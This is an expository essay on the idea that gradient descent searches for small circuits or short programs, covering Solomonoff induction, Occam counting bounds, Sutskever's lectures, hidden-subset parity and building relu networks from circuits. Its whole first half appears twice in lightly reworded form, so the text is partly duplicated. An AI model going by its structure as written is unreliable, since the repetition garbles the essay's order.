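# Gradient descent as program search: can trained neural networks find small circuits and small-memory programs?

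## What does it mean to say that training a network searches for a program?

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The output for a given input depends on the network's weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. The trained network often does well on new inputs too, and theorists have not agreed on why. A large network usually has enough weights to store its training examples one by one, which would not help it with new inputs.

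One proposed explanation for why trained networks handle new cases borrows from the theory of computation. On this view, training amounts to a rough search, using little computation, for a small circuit or short program that accounts for the data. If a small circuit or program accounts for a great many examples, it has probably captured the rule behind them, so it should handle new cases too. The idea has prominent supporters in the AI industry and some sharp critics. The two sides often argue about different claims, because the same slogan covers claims of very different strength.

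### Networks, circuits and machines

A network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a fixed architecture (the number of layers and neurons), each setting w of the weights determines a function f_w from inputs to outputs. The map from w to f_w is called the parameter-function map. Many settings give the same function, a property called degeneracy. For instance, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights don't affect the function.

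The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random weights. At each step it draws a small random batch of examples, measures the network's error on them with a loss function L, and changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers that error:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is a small step size and ∇L(w) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient efficiently. The update rule uses only local information and contains no term for circuits, programs or their size.

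A Boolean circuit is a fixed wiring of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. For example, the circuit (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) has four gates and depth three, and computes the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A circuit only takes inputs of one length, whereas a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, takes inputs of any length. The machine applies a finite table of rules to symbols on an unlimited tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program given to them as data. A program's running time is the number of steps it takes, and its space, or working memory, is the most bits it must store at once, not counting its read-only input.

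Neurons can act as logic gates. If a and b are bits, relu(a + b − 1) is their AND, 1 − a is NOT a, and 1 − relu(1 − a − b) is their OR. So a network with suitable weights is a circuit. Unlike a circuit's wiring, the weights can be changed smoothly, which SGD requires.

### The ideal method, and why nobody can run it

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have complexity close to a million, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the full list of results. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other.

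Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of artificial intelligence, built a method of prediction on this idea in 1964. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, gives it in the following form. Produce a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so that a program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|). The prior probability of a string x is then the chance that a random program prints something beginning with x:

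P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by discarding every program that contradicts the bits so far and taking a weighted vote among the rest. Short programs dominate the vote, but every remaining program contributes to the prediction.

Its main guarantee concerns the total error over a whole sequence. Suppose that a source P₁, which can be any computable probability distribution, generates the bits. Then

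E[ Σ (P(next bit is 1 | bits so far) − P₁(next bit is 1 | bits so far))² ] ≤ −½ ln P(P₁) ≈ ½ K(P₁) ln 2

where the expectation runs over sequences from the source, the sum runs over all predictions, and P(P₁) is the weight that the method gives in advance to the true source. In words: the squared gaps between the method's probabilities and the true ones add up to no more than about a third of the source's complexity in bits, however long the sequence. For a source of 400 bits the limit is about 139. On average, then, fewer than 14,000 predictions can miss the true probability by more than 0.1, even in an endless sequence. The guarantee needs no assumption that the source is simple, only that it is computable, though for a complicated source the limit is correspondingly loose.

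Nobody can run the method, because proving that a program is the shortest one for some data requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running without printing anything, and by Alan Turing's halting theorem no general procedure can tell which of them will eventually stop. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places several versions of Solomonoff's prior in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable.

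Computable substitutes exist, but they are impractically slow. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a share of time proportional to 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. It finds a solution of length |p| and running time t within about 2t × 2^|p| steps. A 400-bit solution is only as long as fifty characters of text, but Özkural points out that finding it would take on the order of 2^400, or roughly 10^120, times its own running time.

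### Why a small circuit that fits the data should predict well

Circuits avoid the halting problem because signals pass through a circuit only once, so the computation always ends. They also have their own guarantee, which follows from counting alone.

Suppose a learner outputs only circuits with at most T gates, where T also counts the input bits, a common convention. We can write each circuit as an ordered list of gates, each of which has one of three types and reads at most two wires. Each of a gate's two inputs can come from at most T wires, so there are at most 3T² possibilities per gate and at most (3T²)^T circuits. This count includes smaller circuits, since we can pad them with unused gates. For T = 1,000, each gate has 3,000,000 possibilities and takes about 21.5 bits to specify, so a whole circuit takes about 21,500 bits. Counting the inputs separately makes little difference, since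 a circuit with 1,000 gates and another 1,000 input bits would take about 23,500 bits.

Now take one particular circuit and suppose that it errs on more than a fraction ε of the inputs from some source. The chance that it nevertheless gets m independent examples from that source all right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Write N for the number of circuits. The chance that any bad circuit at all survives the m examples is at most N e^(−εm). Set that equal to a small number δ, the risk one is willing to run, and solve for ε:

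ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

With T = 1,000, ln N is about 14,914. For 300,000 examples and a risk δ of one in a hundred, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so ε = 14,919 / 300,000, or 4.97%. This means that, with 99% confidence, every circuit of this size that fits all the examples errs on fewer than 5% of new inputs. Cutting the risk to one in a million raises ε only to 4.98%.

This is the counting bound, also called an Occam bound after the maxim to prefer simple explanations. It holds no matter how the learner found the circuit, and whether or not the true rule is itself a small circuit. It requires that new inputs come from the same source as the examples, that the learner choose the class of circuits before looking at the data, and that the circuit fit every example. If the circuit gets some training examples wrong, a similar argument limits the gap between training error and true error, but this bound involves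 a square root, which makes it weaker. For the same numbers, it allows a gap of up to 16 percentage points.

The bound depends heavily on circuit size. It falls to about 0.35% at 100 gates and rises to 65% at 10,000 gates, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. For a network with a million weights of 16 bits each, the formula gives an error of 3,700%, which is no limit. So the raw size of a modern network cannot explain its success. One possible explanation is that the function training arrives at has a description far shorter than the list of weights that implements it.

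A small change to the argument covers that case. Give every function h a code of L(h) bits, such that no code is the beginning of another, and allow it a share δ × 2^(−L(h)) of the total risk. The shares add up to at most δ, and the bound becomes

error of h ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

for all functions that fit the data at once. Nobody has to choose a size in advance any more. The weighting by 2^(−length) is Solomonoff's, applied now to an ordinary finite sample. What remains open is whether SGD in fact ends at functions with small L(h), and the claim that training searches for programs is an answer to that question.

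### From short programs to small circuits

By 2015, people in online discussions had made the step from programs to circuits. They reasoned roughly that since Solomonoff's programs may never halt, one could search over logic circuits instead. Circuits are discrete, and changing one gate can completely change the output, so the gates would be replaced with units that work on real numbers and respond gradually to small changes. These units form an ordinary neural network, and the search can then follow the gradient. Critics replied that although a search over circuits is computable, nobody has an efficient general method for finding the smallest circuit that fits given data, and SGD isn't guaranteed to find it.

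The best-known statement of the idea comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director at the time, in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a 2018 lecture at MIT. He began with the theorem that the shortest program that does well on the data generalises as well as possible. He said that finding this program is intractable because a small change to a program can change its behaviour completely. With circuits, however, "you can just find the best small circuit" by backpropagation, which he called the miraculous fact on which the rest of AI stands. He described a 50-layer network as a parallel computer that runs for 50 time steps, and noted that even two hidden layers of threshold neurons can sort n numbers of n bits each.

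He qualified the claim in the same lecture, so he did not mean "the best small circuit" as a theorem about all data. He said that it is easy to design artificial data sets for which one cannot find the best network, though this did not seem to be a problem in practice. Answering a question afterwards, he added that even for networks with very few neurons, there are families of data sets for which finding the best weights is NP-complete, that is, as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. "We just try gradient descent anyway," he said, "and somehow it works."

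The word "small" is also ambiguous. In the 2018 lecture, the circuit is the network itself, whose size the engineer chooses. The counting bound then applies directly if the weights hold few enough bits for the number of training examples. Many successful networks are much too big to meet this condition.

Sutskever returned to the subject in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute. According to the machine-made transcript that accompanies *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he went through the counting argument, called it three lines of mathematics, and stressed that training and test data must come from the same distribution. He then compared SGD on a hundred-layer network to a program search over a computer with a certain amount of memory and a certain number of steps, a "miniature Kolmogorov compressor". Memory matters in this comparison. A recurrent network reads its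 input piece by piece and carries forward only a hidden state of fixed size. Sutskever attributed the large improvement made by the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to this bottleneck in recurrent networks. He suggested that a recurrent network with a large enough hidden state might have done as well.

Sutskever also said that bigger networks approximate the ideal compressor better and better. This seems to conflict with the counting bound, which gets worse as networks get bigger. Both can hold only if a large network is biased toward small circuits among all those it could implement, and Sutskever did not say where such a bias would come from.

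In the discussion of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by the pseudonymous OMN, one participant suggested that width acts as parallelism. On this view, a wide enough network trained with SGD searches the whole space of circuits up to some depth, and does so efficiently because overlapping circuits share parts. Another participant objected that a network of fixed size has no unlimited tape, so it cannot even add 1 to a binary number of arbitrary length. The objection is correct, but it applies only to the comparison with unbounded Solomonoff induction, and a search over bounded programs would still be remarkable.

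A network could not start with a separate copy of every 1,000-gate circuit, because there are up to 10^6,477 of them. But circuits can share parts, and a network with 21,517 connections already has that many subnetworks, counted by which connections each one keeps. Commenters on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* disagreed about whether a network could contain every circuit. One thought the space of circuits too large for any network to cover, while another cited work suggesting that a modest number of extra neurons is enough to make a given circuit approximately present from the beginning. A third observation in that discussion seems to me decisive for a search by gradients, whatever the count. SGD has no tendency to strengthen a hidden subnetwork that detects dogs only after everything around it is disconnected.

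## What does it mean to say that training a network searches for a program?

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. How it does this depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The trained network often does well on new inputs too, but theorists have no agreed explanation for this. A large network usually has enough weights to match the examples by memorizing them, which would not help it with new inputs.

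One proposed explanation for why trained networks can handle new cases draws on the theory of computation. It treats training as a rough search that uses little computation to look for a small circuit or a short program that accounts for the data. A small device that accounts for a great many examples has probably captured the rule behind them, so it should handle new cases too. The idea has prominent supporters in the AI industry and some sharp critics. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they use the same slogan for claims of very different strength.

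### Networks, circuits and machines

A network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the number of layers and neurons (the architecture) is fixed, any setting w of the weights determines a function f_w from inputs to outputs. The map from w to f_w is called the parameter-function map. Many settings give the same function, which is called degeneracy. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, changing its incoming weights doesn't change the function.

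The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random weights. At each step it draws a small random batch of examples, measures the network's error on them with a loss function L, and changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers that error:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is a small step size and ∇L(w) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient efficiently. The rule uses only local information and has no term for circuits, programs or their size.

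A Boolean circuit is a fixed wiring of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The circuit (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) computes the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has four gates and depth three. Each circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length, whereas a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, accepts inputs of any length. It applies a finite table of rules to symbols on an unlimited tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program supplied to them as data. A program's running time is the number of steps it takes. Its working memory, also called space, is the number of bits it must keep at any one moment, not counting its read-only input.

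Neurons can act as logic gates. If a and b are bits, relu(a + b − 1) is their AND, 1 − a is NOT a, and 1 − relu(1 − a − b) is their OR. So a network with suitable weights is a circuit. Unlike a circuit's wiring, the weights can vary smoothly, which SGD requires.

### The ideal method, and why nobody can run it

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal machine. A million zeros have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have complexity close to a million, because usually no program that prints them is much shorter than the sequence itself. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other.

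Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of artificial intelligence, built a method of prediction on this idea in 1964. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, gives it in the following form. Produce a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so that a program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|). The prior probability of a string x is then the chance that a random program prints something beginning with x:

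P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by discarding every program that contradicts the bits so far and taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Short programs dominate the average, but every program consistent with the data contributes to it.

Its main guarantee concerns the total error over a whole sequence. Suppose that a source P₁, which can be any computable probability distribution, generates the bits. Then

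E[ Σ (P(next bit is 1 | bits so far) − P₁(next bit is 1 | bits so far))² ] ≤ −½ ln P(P₁) ≈ ½ K(P₁) ln 2

where the expectation runs over sequences from the source, the sum runs over all predictions, and P(P₁) is the weight that the method gives in advance to the true source. In words: the squared gaps between the method's probabilities and the true ones add up to no more than about 0.35 times the source's complexity in bits, however long the sequence. For a source of 400 bits the limit is about 139. On average, then, fewer than 14,000 predictions can miss the true probability by more than 0.1, even in an endless sequence. The source need not be simple, only computable, though for a complicated source the limit is correspondingly loose.

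Nobody can run the method, because proving that a program is the shortest one for some data requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these keep running without printing anything, and Alan Turing's halting theorem shows that no general procedure can tell which of them will eventually stop. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) placed several versions of Solomonoff's prior in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable.

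Computable substitutes exist, but they are far too slow to be practical. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a share of time proportional to 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. If a solution p runs in t steps, the search finds it within about 2t × 2^|p| steps. Özkural points out that for a 400-bit solution, the length of fifty characters of text, the search takes on the order of 2^400 (roughly 10^120) times as long as running the solution itself.

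### Why a small circuit that fits the data should predict well

Circuits avoid the halting problem because signals pass through a circuit once and then the computation ends. They also have their own guarantee, which can be proved by counting alone.

Suppose a learner only outputs circuits with at most T gates, listed in order. Each gate has one of three types and reads at most two wires. If T counts the input bits along with the gates, a common convention, then each of a gate's two inputs can come from at most T wires. That gives at most 3T² possibilities per gate and at most (3T²)^T circuits. This count includes smaller circuits, since they can be padded with idle gates. For T = 1,000, each gate has up to 3,000,000 possibilities and takes about 21.5 bits to specify, so specifying a circuit takes about 21,500 bits. A circuit with 1,000 gates and a further 1,000 input bits would take about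 23,500, so the convention makes little difference.

Now take one particular circuit and suppose that it errs on more than a fraction ε of the inputs from some source. The chance that it nevertheless gets m independent examples from that source all right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Write N for the number of circuits. The chance that any bad circuit at all survives the m examples is at most N e^(−εm). Set that equal to a small number δ, the risk one is willing to run, and solve for ε:

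ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

With T = 1,000, ln N is about 14,914. For 300,000 examples and a risk of one in a hundred, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so ε = 14,919 / 300,000, or 4.97%. This means that, with 99% confidence, every circuit of this size that fits all 300,000 examples errs on fewer than 5% of new inputs. Cutting the risk to one in a million raises ε only to 4.98%.

This is the counting bound, also called an Occam bound after the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations. It holds however the learner found the circuit, and whether or not the true rule is itself a small circuit. It requires that new inputs come from the same source as the examples, that the class of circuits be chosen before the learner sees the data, and that the circuit fit every training example. If the circuit gets some training examples wrong, a similar argument limits the gap between training error and true error, but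 that limit involves a square root, and for the same numbers it allows a gap of up to 16 percentage points.

The error bound depends heavily on circuit size. It falls to about 0.35% at 100 gates but reaches 65% at 10,000, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. For a network with a million weights of 16 bits each, the formula gives 3,700%, which places no limit on the error. Counting the weights of a modern network therefore cannot explain its success. One possible explanation is that training finds a function with a description far shorter than the list of weights that implements it.

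A small change to the argument covers that case. Give every function h a code of L(h) bits, such that no code is the beginning of another, and allow it a share δ × 2^(−L(h)) of the total risk. The shares add up to at most δ, and the bound becomes

error of h ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

for all functions that fit the data at once. Nobody has to choose a size in advance any more. The weighting by 2^(−length) is Solomonoff's, applied now to an ordinary finite sample. Whether SGD in fact ends at functions with small L(h) is a separate matter, and the claim that training searches for programs is, at bottom, the claim that it does.

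### From short programs to small circuits

By 2015, people were discussing the step from programs to circuits online. They reasoned roughly that because Solomonoff's programs may never halt, one could search over logic circuits instead. Circuits are discrete, and changing one gate can change the output completely, so the gates would be replaced with units that work on real numbers and respond gradually to small changes. The result is an ordinary neural network, which can be trained by following the gradient. Critics replied that although a search over circuits is computable, nobody has an efficient general method for finding the smallest circuit that fits given data, and SGD is not guaranteed to find it.

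The best-known statement of the idea comes from *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a 2018 lecture at MIT by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its research director. He began with the theorem that the shortest program that does well on the data gives the best possible generalisation. He said that finding this program is intractable because a small change to a program can change its behaviour completely. But with circuits, he said, "you can just find the best small circuit" by backpropagation, a fact he called miraculous and treated as the foundation of the rest of AI. He described a 50-layer network as a parallel computer that gets 50 time steps to run, and noted that even two hidden layers of threshold neurons are enough to sort n numbers of n bits each.

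He qualified the claim in the same lecture. He said it is easy to design artificial data sets for which one cannot find the best network, though this did not seem to be a problem in practice. Answering a question afterwards, he added that even for networks with very few neurons, there are families of data sets for which finding the best weights is NP-complete, that is, as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. He described the field's approach as "we just try gradient descent anyway, and somehow it works." So he did not present his claim about "the best small circuit" as a theorem about all data.

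The word "small" is also ambiguous. In the 2018 lecture, the circuit is the network itself, and the engineer chooses its size. The counting bound then applies directly if the examples far outnumber the bits in the weights, but many successful networks are much too big to meet that condition.

Sutskever returned to the subject in 2023, at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. According to the machine-made transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he went through the counting argument in words, called it three lines of mathematics, and stressed that training and test data must come from the same distribution. He then compared SGD on a hundred-layer network to a program search over a computer with a certain amount of memory and number of steps, a "miniature Kolmogorov compressor". Memory matters in this comparison because a recurrent network reads its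 input piece by piece and carries forward only a hidden state of fixed size. Sutskever thought this bottleneck explained why the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was such a large improvement. He suggested that a recurrent network with a big enough hidden state might do as well.

He also said that bigger networks approximate the ideal compressor better and better. This seems to conflict with the counting bound, which gets worse as networks grow. Both can hold only if a large network is biased toward small circuits among all those it could implement, and that bias would then need explaining.

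In the discussion that followed *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by the pseudonymous OMN, one participant argued that a network's width lets it search in parallel. On this view, a wide enough network under SGD searches the whole space of circuits up to some depth, and does so efficiently because overlapping circuits share their parts. Another participant objected that a network of fixed size has no unlimited tape, so it cannot even add 1 to a binary number of arbitrary length. The objection is correct, but it applies only to the comparison with unbounded Solomonoff induction, and a search over bounded programs would still be remarkable.

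A network can't start with a separate copy of every 1,000-gate circuit, because there are up to 10^6,477 of them. But subnetworks can share parts, and a network with about 21,500 connections already has that many subnetworks, counted by which connections one keeps. Commenters on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* disagreed about whether a network could contain all the circuits at the start. One thought there were too many, while another cited work suggesting that a modest surplus of neurons is enough to make a given circuit approximately present. Even if a circuit is present, that may not help much. Another comment pointed out that if a subnetwork detects dogs only after one disconnects everything around it, nothing makes SGD strengthen it.

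Experiments also count against the idea that a wide network simply makes many independent attempts in parallel. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, generated data with a small network of four hidden neurons, trained networks of the same size to imitate it, and kept the starting weights from which training succeeded. If width only added more attempts, those starting weights should still lead to success inside a larger network. But when one randomly initialised neuron was added, only about 65% of runs succeeded. They also measured the failure rate of 4,000 four-neuron networks and calculated how fast failures should decline with width if every four-neuron subnetwork were an independent attempt. An eight-neuron network contains 70 such subnetworks, so it should almost never fail. In the experiments, the failure rate fell far more slowly with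 width. They argue that width helps because extra neurons add directions in which SGD can escape from a poor solution. Although these are mostly toy problems, the results show that "search" cannot just mean trying independent candidates in parallel.

A different account attributes the preference for simple functions to the parameter-function map. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, contains the slides of a talk by Lucius Bushnaq and a debate among the three about them. Bushnaq started from programs of a fixed length, say 100 bits. A function whose essential code takes 10 bits leaves 90 bits free, so 2^90 programs compute it, while only 2^70 programs compute a function that needs 30 bits. A random program is then about a million times more likely to compute the simpler function. Bushnaq proposed that simple functions likewise leave more of a network's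 weights free and so occupy exponentially more of the space of weight settings, which means that even a fairly crude local search will tend to find one.

Bushnaq called the result a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Solomonoff induction and stressed that the slides were not rigorous. Dmitry objected that which solutions SGD can find matters more than which ones fill the most parameter space. Bushnaq agreed and described the slides as a simplified account. He later sketched a proof, in *Proof idea*, that an idealised learner that averages over all weights would carry out a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. The proof does not cover SGD.

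### Is this more than function fitting?

By early 2026, advocates of the hypothesis were describing it in terms of program synthesis. They proposed that deep learning works because it performs a tractable search for simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. They used "program" to mean any solution composed of small pieces that each act on only a few inputs, like the gates of a circuit.

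Some critics reply that a network is an arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size and running time, so training never compares circuits of different sizes. Advocates compare the network to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a fixed grid of logic blocks that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Every configuration file has the same length, but the circuits differ enormously in complexity because a configuration can leave most of the grid unused. Similarly, degeneracy allows a network's effective circuit to be much smaller than the network itself. This seems a good answer, but it leaves open whether training makes the effective circuit small.

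A blunter objection is that the hypothesis only renames function fitting. Every program computes a function, and training fits a function to data, so the word "program" may add nothing. People who evolve programs by mutation and selection have long described their own work as generalised curve-fitting.

The advocates agree that program search is a kind of function fitting, but they do not think all function fitting is program search. Fitting a polynomial, for example, is not program search in any interesting sense, because the practitioner has chosen a narrow family of curves in advance. They hold that deep learning differs because its search space includes practically every efficiently computable function, and because it tends towards simple solutions within that space even though the loss has no explicit term for simplicity.

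The second of these, the lean towards simplicity, matters far more than the first. A lookup table can also represent every function on n bits, but its filled entries give no information about the empty ones. Without the lean towards simplicity, the critics would be right that "program search" is only a label. With it, the hypothesis has two consequences that plain function fitting lacks, and researchers can check both. Of the many functions that agree with the training examples, training should pick one with a small circuit, and someone who inspects the trained network should find a working procedure rather than a table of stored answers. Some who find the label empty still accept a moderate version of the claim, and expect training to find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest.

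### Three strengths of the claim

It helps to separate the versions, because evidence for one regularly turns up as support for another.

The weak version is that for every small circuit, there is a moderately sized network that can express it, meaning that some setting of the network's weights computes the same function. The relu formulas above contain the core of the proof, and hardly anyone disputes the claim. By itself, it explains nothing about learning, because the same network can also express a table of memorised answers.

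The middle version is that weights drawn at random produce functions with small circuits far more often than functions without them. The probability of getting each function this way is the network's prior, and Bushnaq's argument about free bits is a reason to expect that prior to favour simple functions. Even if the middle version is true, SGD might still find functions without small circuits, because it does not draw weights at random.

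The strong version is that SGD finds near-minimal circuits. If some circuit with T gates fits the data, training should arrive, in a reasonable number of steps, at a function whose smallest circuit is not much larger than T. Sutskever's 2018 sentence, without his qualifications, amounts to this claim. It is also the version that would let us apply the 5% from the counting bound to a trained network. It is false as a statement about all data, and a very simple function is enough to refute it.

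### Hidden-subset parity

Take inputs of n bits and pick a secret subset S of the positions. The label of an input is 1 if an odd number of the bits in S are 1, and otherwise 0:

parity_S(x) = (sum of x_i over all i in S) mod 2

With n = 5 and S consisting of positions 1 and 4, the input 10010 has label 0 because both relevant bits are 1, and the input 10001 has label 1. Without being told S, the learner sees random inputs with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones.

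This function is simple by every measure so far. Let n be 100 and let S have 10 members. A chain of nine exclusive-ors, built from 36 gates, computes the label, and the other 90 inputs need no wiring. A machine that reads the input from left to right needs one bit of working memory, which it flips whenever it reads a 1 at a position in S. The list of positions is part of the program, so it doesn't count as working memory. There are about 17 trillion subsets of size 10, so specifying S takes 44 bits.

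Very little data is enough to identify S. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each wrong subset fits m random examples with probability 2^(−m). After 54 examples, the chance that any wrong subset of size 10 still fits is below one in a thousand. The computation is also easy. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about which positions belong to S. With a little over 100 examples, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers S in about a million elementary operations, even if the size of S is unknown.

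Ordinary gradient training still fails on it once S has more than a handful of members, because a partly correct guess at S predicts no better than chance, so the gradient gives almost no information about S. Kaarel raised this example against Bushnaq's slides in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, pointing out that a network struggles to learn which inputs went into an exclusive-or, although a person might well think of trying linear algebra.

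Parity may be just the kind of artificial data set that Sutskever had set aside, and photographs and sentences may be nothing like it. If so, deep learning succeeds partly because natural data has some property besides having a small circuit, and the claim as usually stated leaves that property out.

### Four links

Four separate conditions must hold for the slogan to explain anything, and parity helps to tell them apart. First, a network of limited size and memory must be able to compute the function (expression), which is easy for parity. Second, simple functions must occupy a larger share of the weight settings than complicated ones that fit the same data (bias). Parity already raises a difficulty here, since a function can have a tiny circuit and still occupy a minute share of the weight settings. Third, gradient descent must be able to get from random weights to the function in a feasible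 number of steps (reachability), which it fails to do for parity. Fourth, the network must perform well on new data because the function it found is simple (generalisation). The counting bound supports this for new inputs from the same source, if the function really is simple. It doesn't support it for inputs from a different source, because a circuit that matches the parity on every training example may still be wrong on every input of a kind that the examples left out.

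## What can a network of fixed size and memory compute?

Writing down one setting of the weights that works is enough to show that a network can compute a function. Theorists usually find those weights by taking a circuit or a program for the function and replacing its parts with neurons. This also gives the number of neurons and layers and the amount of memory that the resulting network uses. These quantities matter more than whether some network can compute the function, since a big enough network can compute any function on a finite set of inputs.

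### From gates to neurons

Take the four-gate circuit for exclusive-or again, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). Three neurons can do its work:

h₁ = relu(1 − a − b)

h₂ = relu(a + b − 1)

output = relu(1 − h₁ − h₂)

The neuron h₁ is 1 only when both bits are 0, so a OR b equals 1 − h₁. The neuron h₂ computes a AND b, so NOT (a AND b) equals 1 − h₂. The output neuron takes the AND of these two values, relu((1 − h₁) + (1 − h₂) − 1), which simplifies to the line above. With a = 1 and b = 0, both hidden neurons are 0 and the output is 1. With a = b = 1, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0. The NOT gate has no neuron of its own because the next neuron can include the subtraction from 1 in its weights and constant.

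The same method works for any circuit. We arrange the gates in layers so that each gate comes after the gates it reads, then replace each gate with a neuron. Where a wire skips a layer, we add a neuron that copies the bit, which works because relu(0) = 0 and relu(1) = 1. All values stay exactly 0 or 1, so no error builds up, however deep the circuit is. The network has at most as many layers as the circuit's depth and, apart from the copying neurons, at most one neuron per gate.

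*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) extends this recipe to many gates, including gates for arithmetic, comparison and taking a maximum. Its networks reproduce a circuit exactly on a digital computer, including arithmetic overflow. On single bits, a NOT takes 3 non-zero parameters, an AND 4, an OR 6 and an exclusive-or 8. For a network that computes the shortest distances between all pairs of k places, the number of parameters grows as k³, because a known circuit for the problem has that size.

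Functions without a small circuit need much larger networks. Kratsios and colleagues fit any function on B bits into a network with on the order of 2^B parameters. One of their constructions works like a lookup table, with a few neurons for each possible input that produce a spike whose height is the right answer. They call the size "wildly infeasible" in the worst case. No design can avoid this exponential growth, because there are 2^(2^B) functions on B bits, while a fixed architecture with P weights of 16 bits each has only 2^(16P) settings. To cover every function on 100 bits, P would have to be at least about 8 × 10^28. Parity of 100 bits, by contrast, takes 99 exclusive-ors, or 297 neurons. The paper's abstract claims that no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks, but this is true only in the sense that a lookup table can also represent any function if it has an entry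 for every input.

### From machines to circuits

If a program's loop stops after T steps, we can give the program fixed wiring by laying the steps out one after another. For a Turing machine that uses s memory cells and runs for T steps, we can write the whole configuration after each step as a row of s cells. Each cell in the row holds the tape symbol at that place, together with the machine's internal state if the head is there or a "no head" mark otherwise.

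In one step the machine changes one symbol and moves its head by at most one cell. The new content of a cell therefore depends only on the old contents of that cell and its two neighbours, and one small circuit can compute it. A row of s copies of this small circuit carries out one step. A stack of T such rows carries out the whole run, with

number of gates = c × T × s

and a depth proportional to T. The constant c depends on the machine's table of rules but not on T or s. For example, a machine with two symbols and seven internal states has 2 × 8 = 16 possible cell contents, which take 4 bits. The small circuit then computes four output bits from twelve input bits. Even as four plain lookup tables it needs fewer than 50,000 gates, and a sensible design needs far fewer.

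The head can reach at most T cells in T steps, so s need not exceed T and the circuit has at most on the order of T² gates. *On the universality of deep learning*, by Abbe and Sandon, gives the same figure as the known size of a network for any Boolean function that a program computes in time T. Most of those gates only copy cells far from the head. A standard rearrangement makes the head follow a route that doesn't depend on the data, which cuts the circuit to the order of T log T gates. Kratsios and colleagues assume a machine with such a route. They give two sizes, of order T log T and T² log T, and describe the result as roughly quadratic.

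Since all T rows are identical, a recurrent network can use a single row of about c × s neurons and feed the row's output back into it T times. It takes as many steps as the stack of rows but has 1/T as many neurons.

### Parity as a loop and as a tree

Parity of n bits shows both layouts at their simplest. The loop keeps one bit h, which starts at 0, and updates it for each input bit x:

h ← relu(h + x) − 2 relu(h + x − 1)

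This is XOR again, since the right-hand side is 1 when h + x is 1, and 0 when h + x is 0 or 2. On the input 1011, h takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, so the parity is 1. The same two neurons work for inputs of any length. If we lay the loop out as a circuit, it becomes a chain of n − 1 XOR gates, where each gate after the first needs the output of the one before it.

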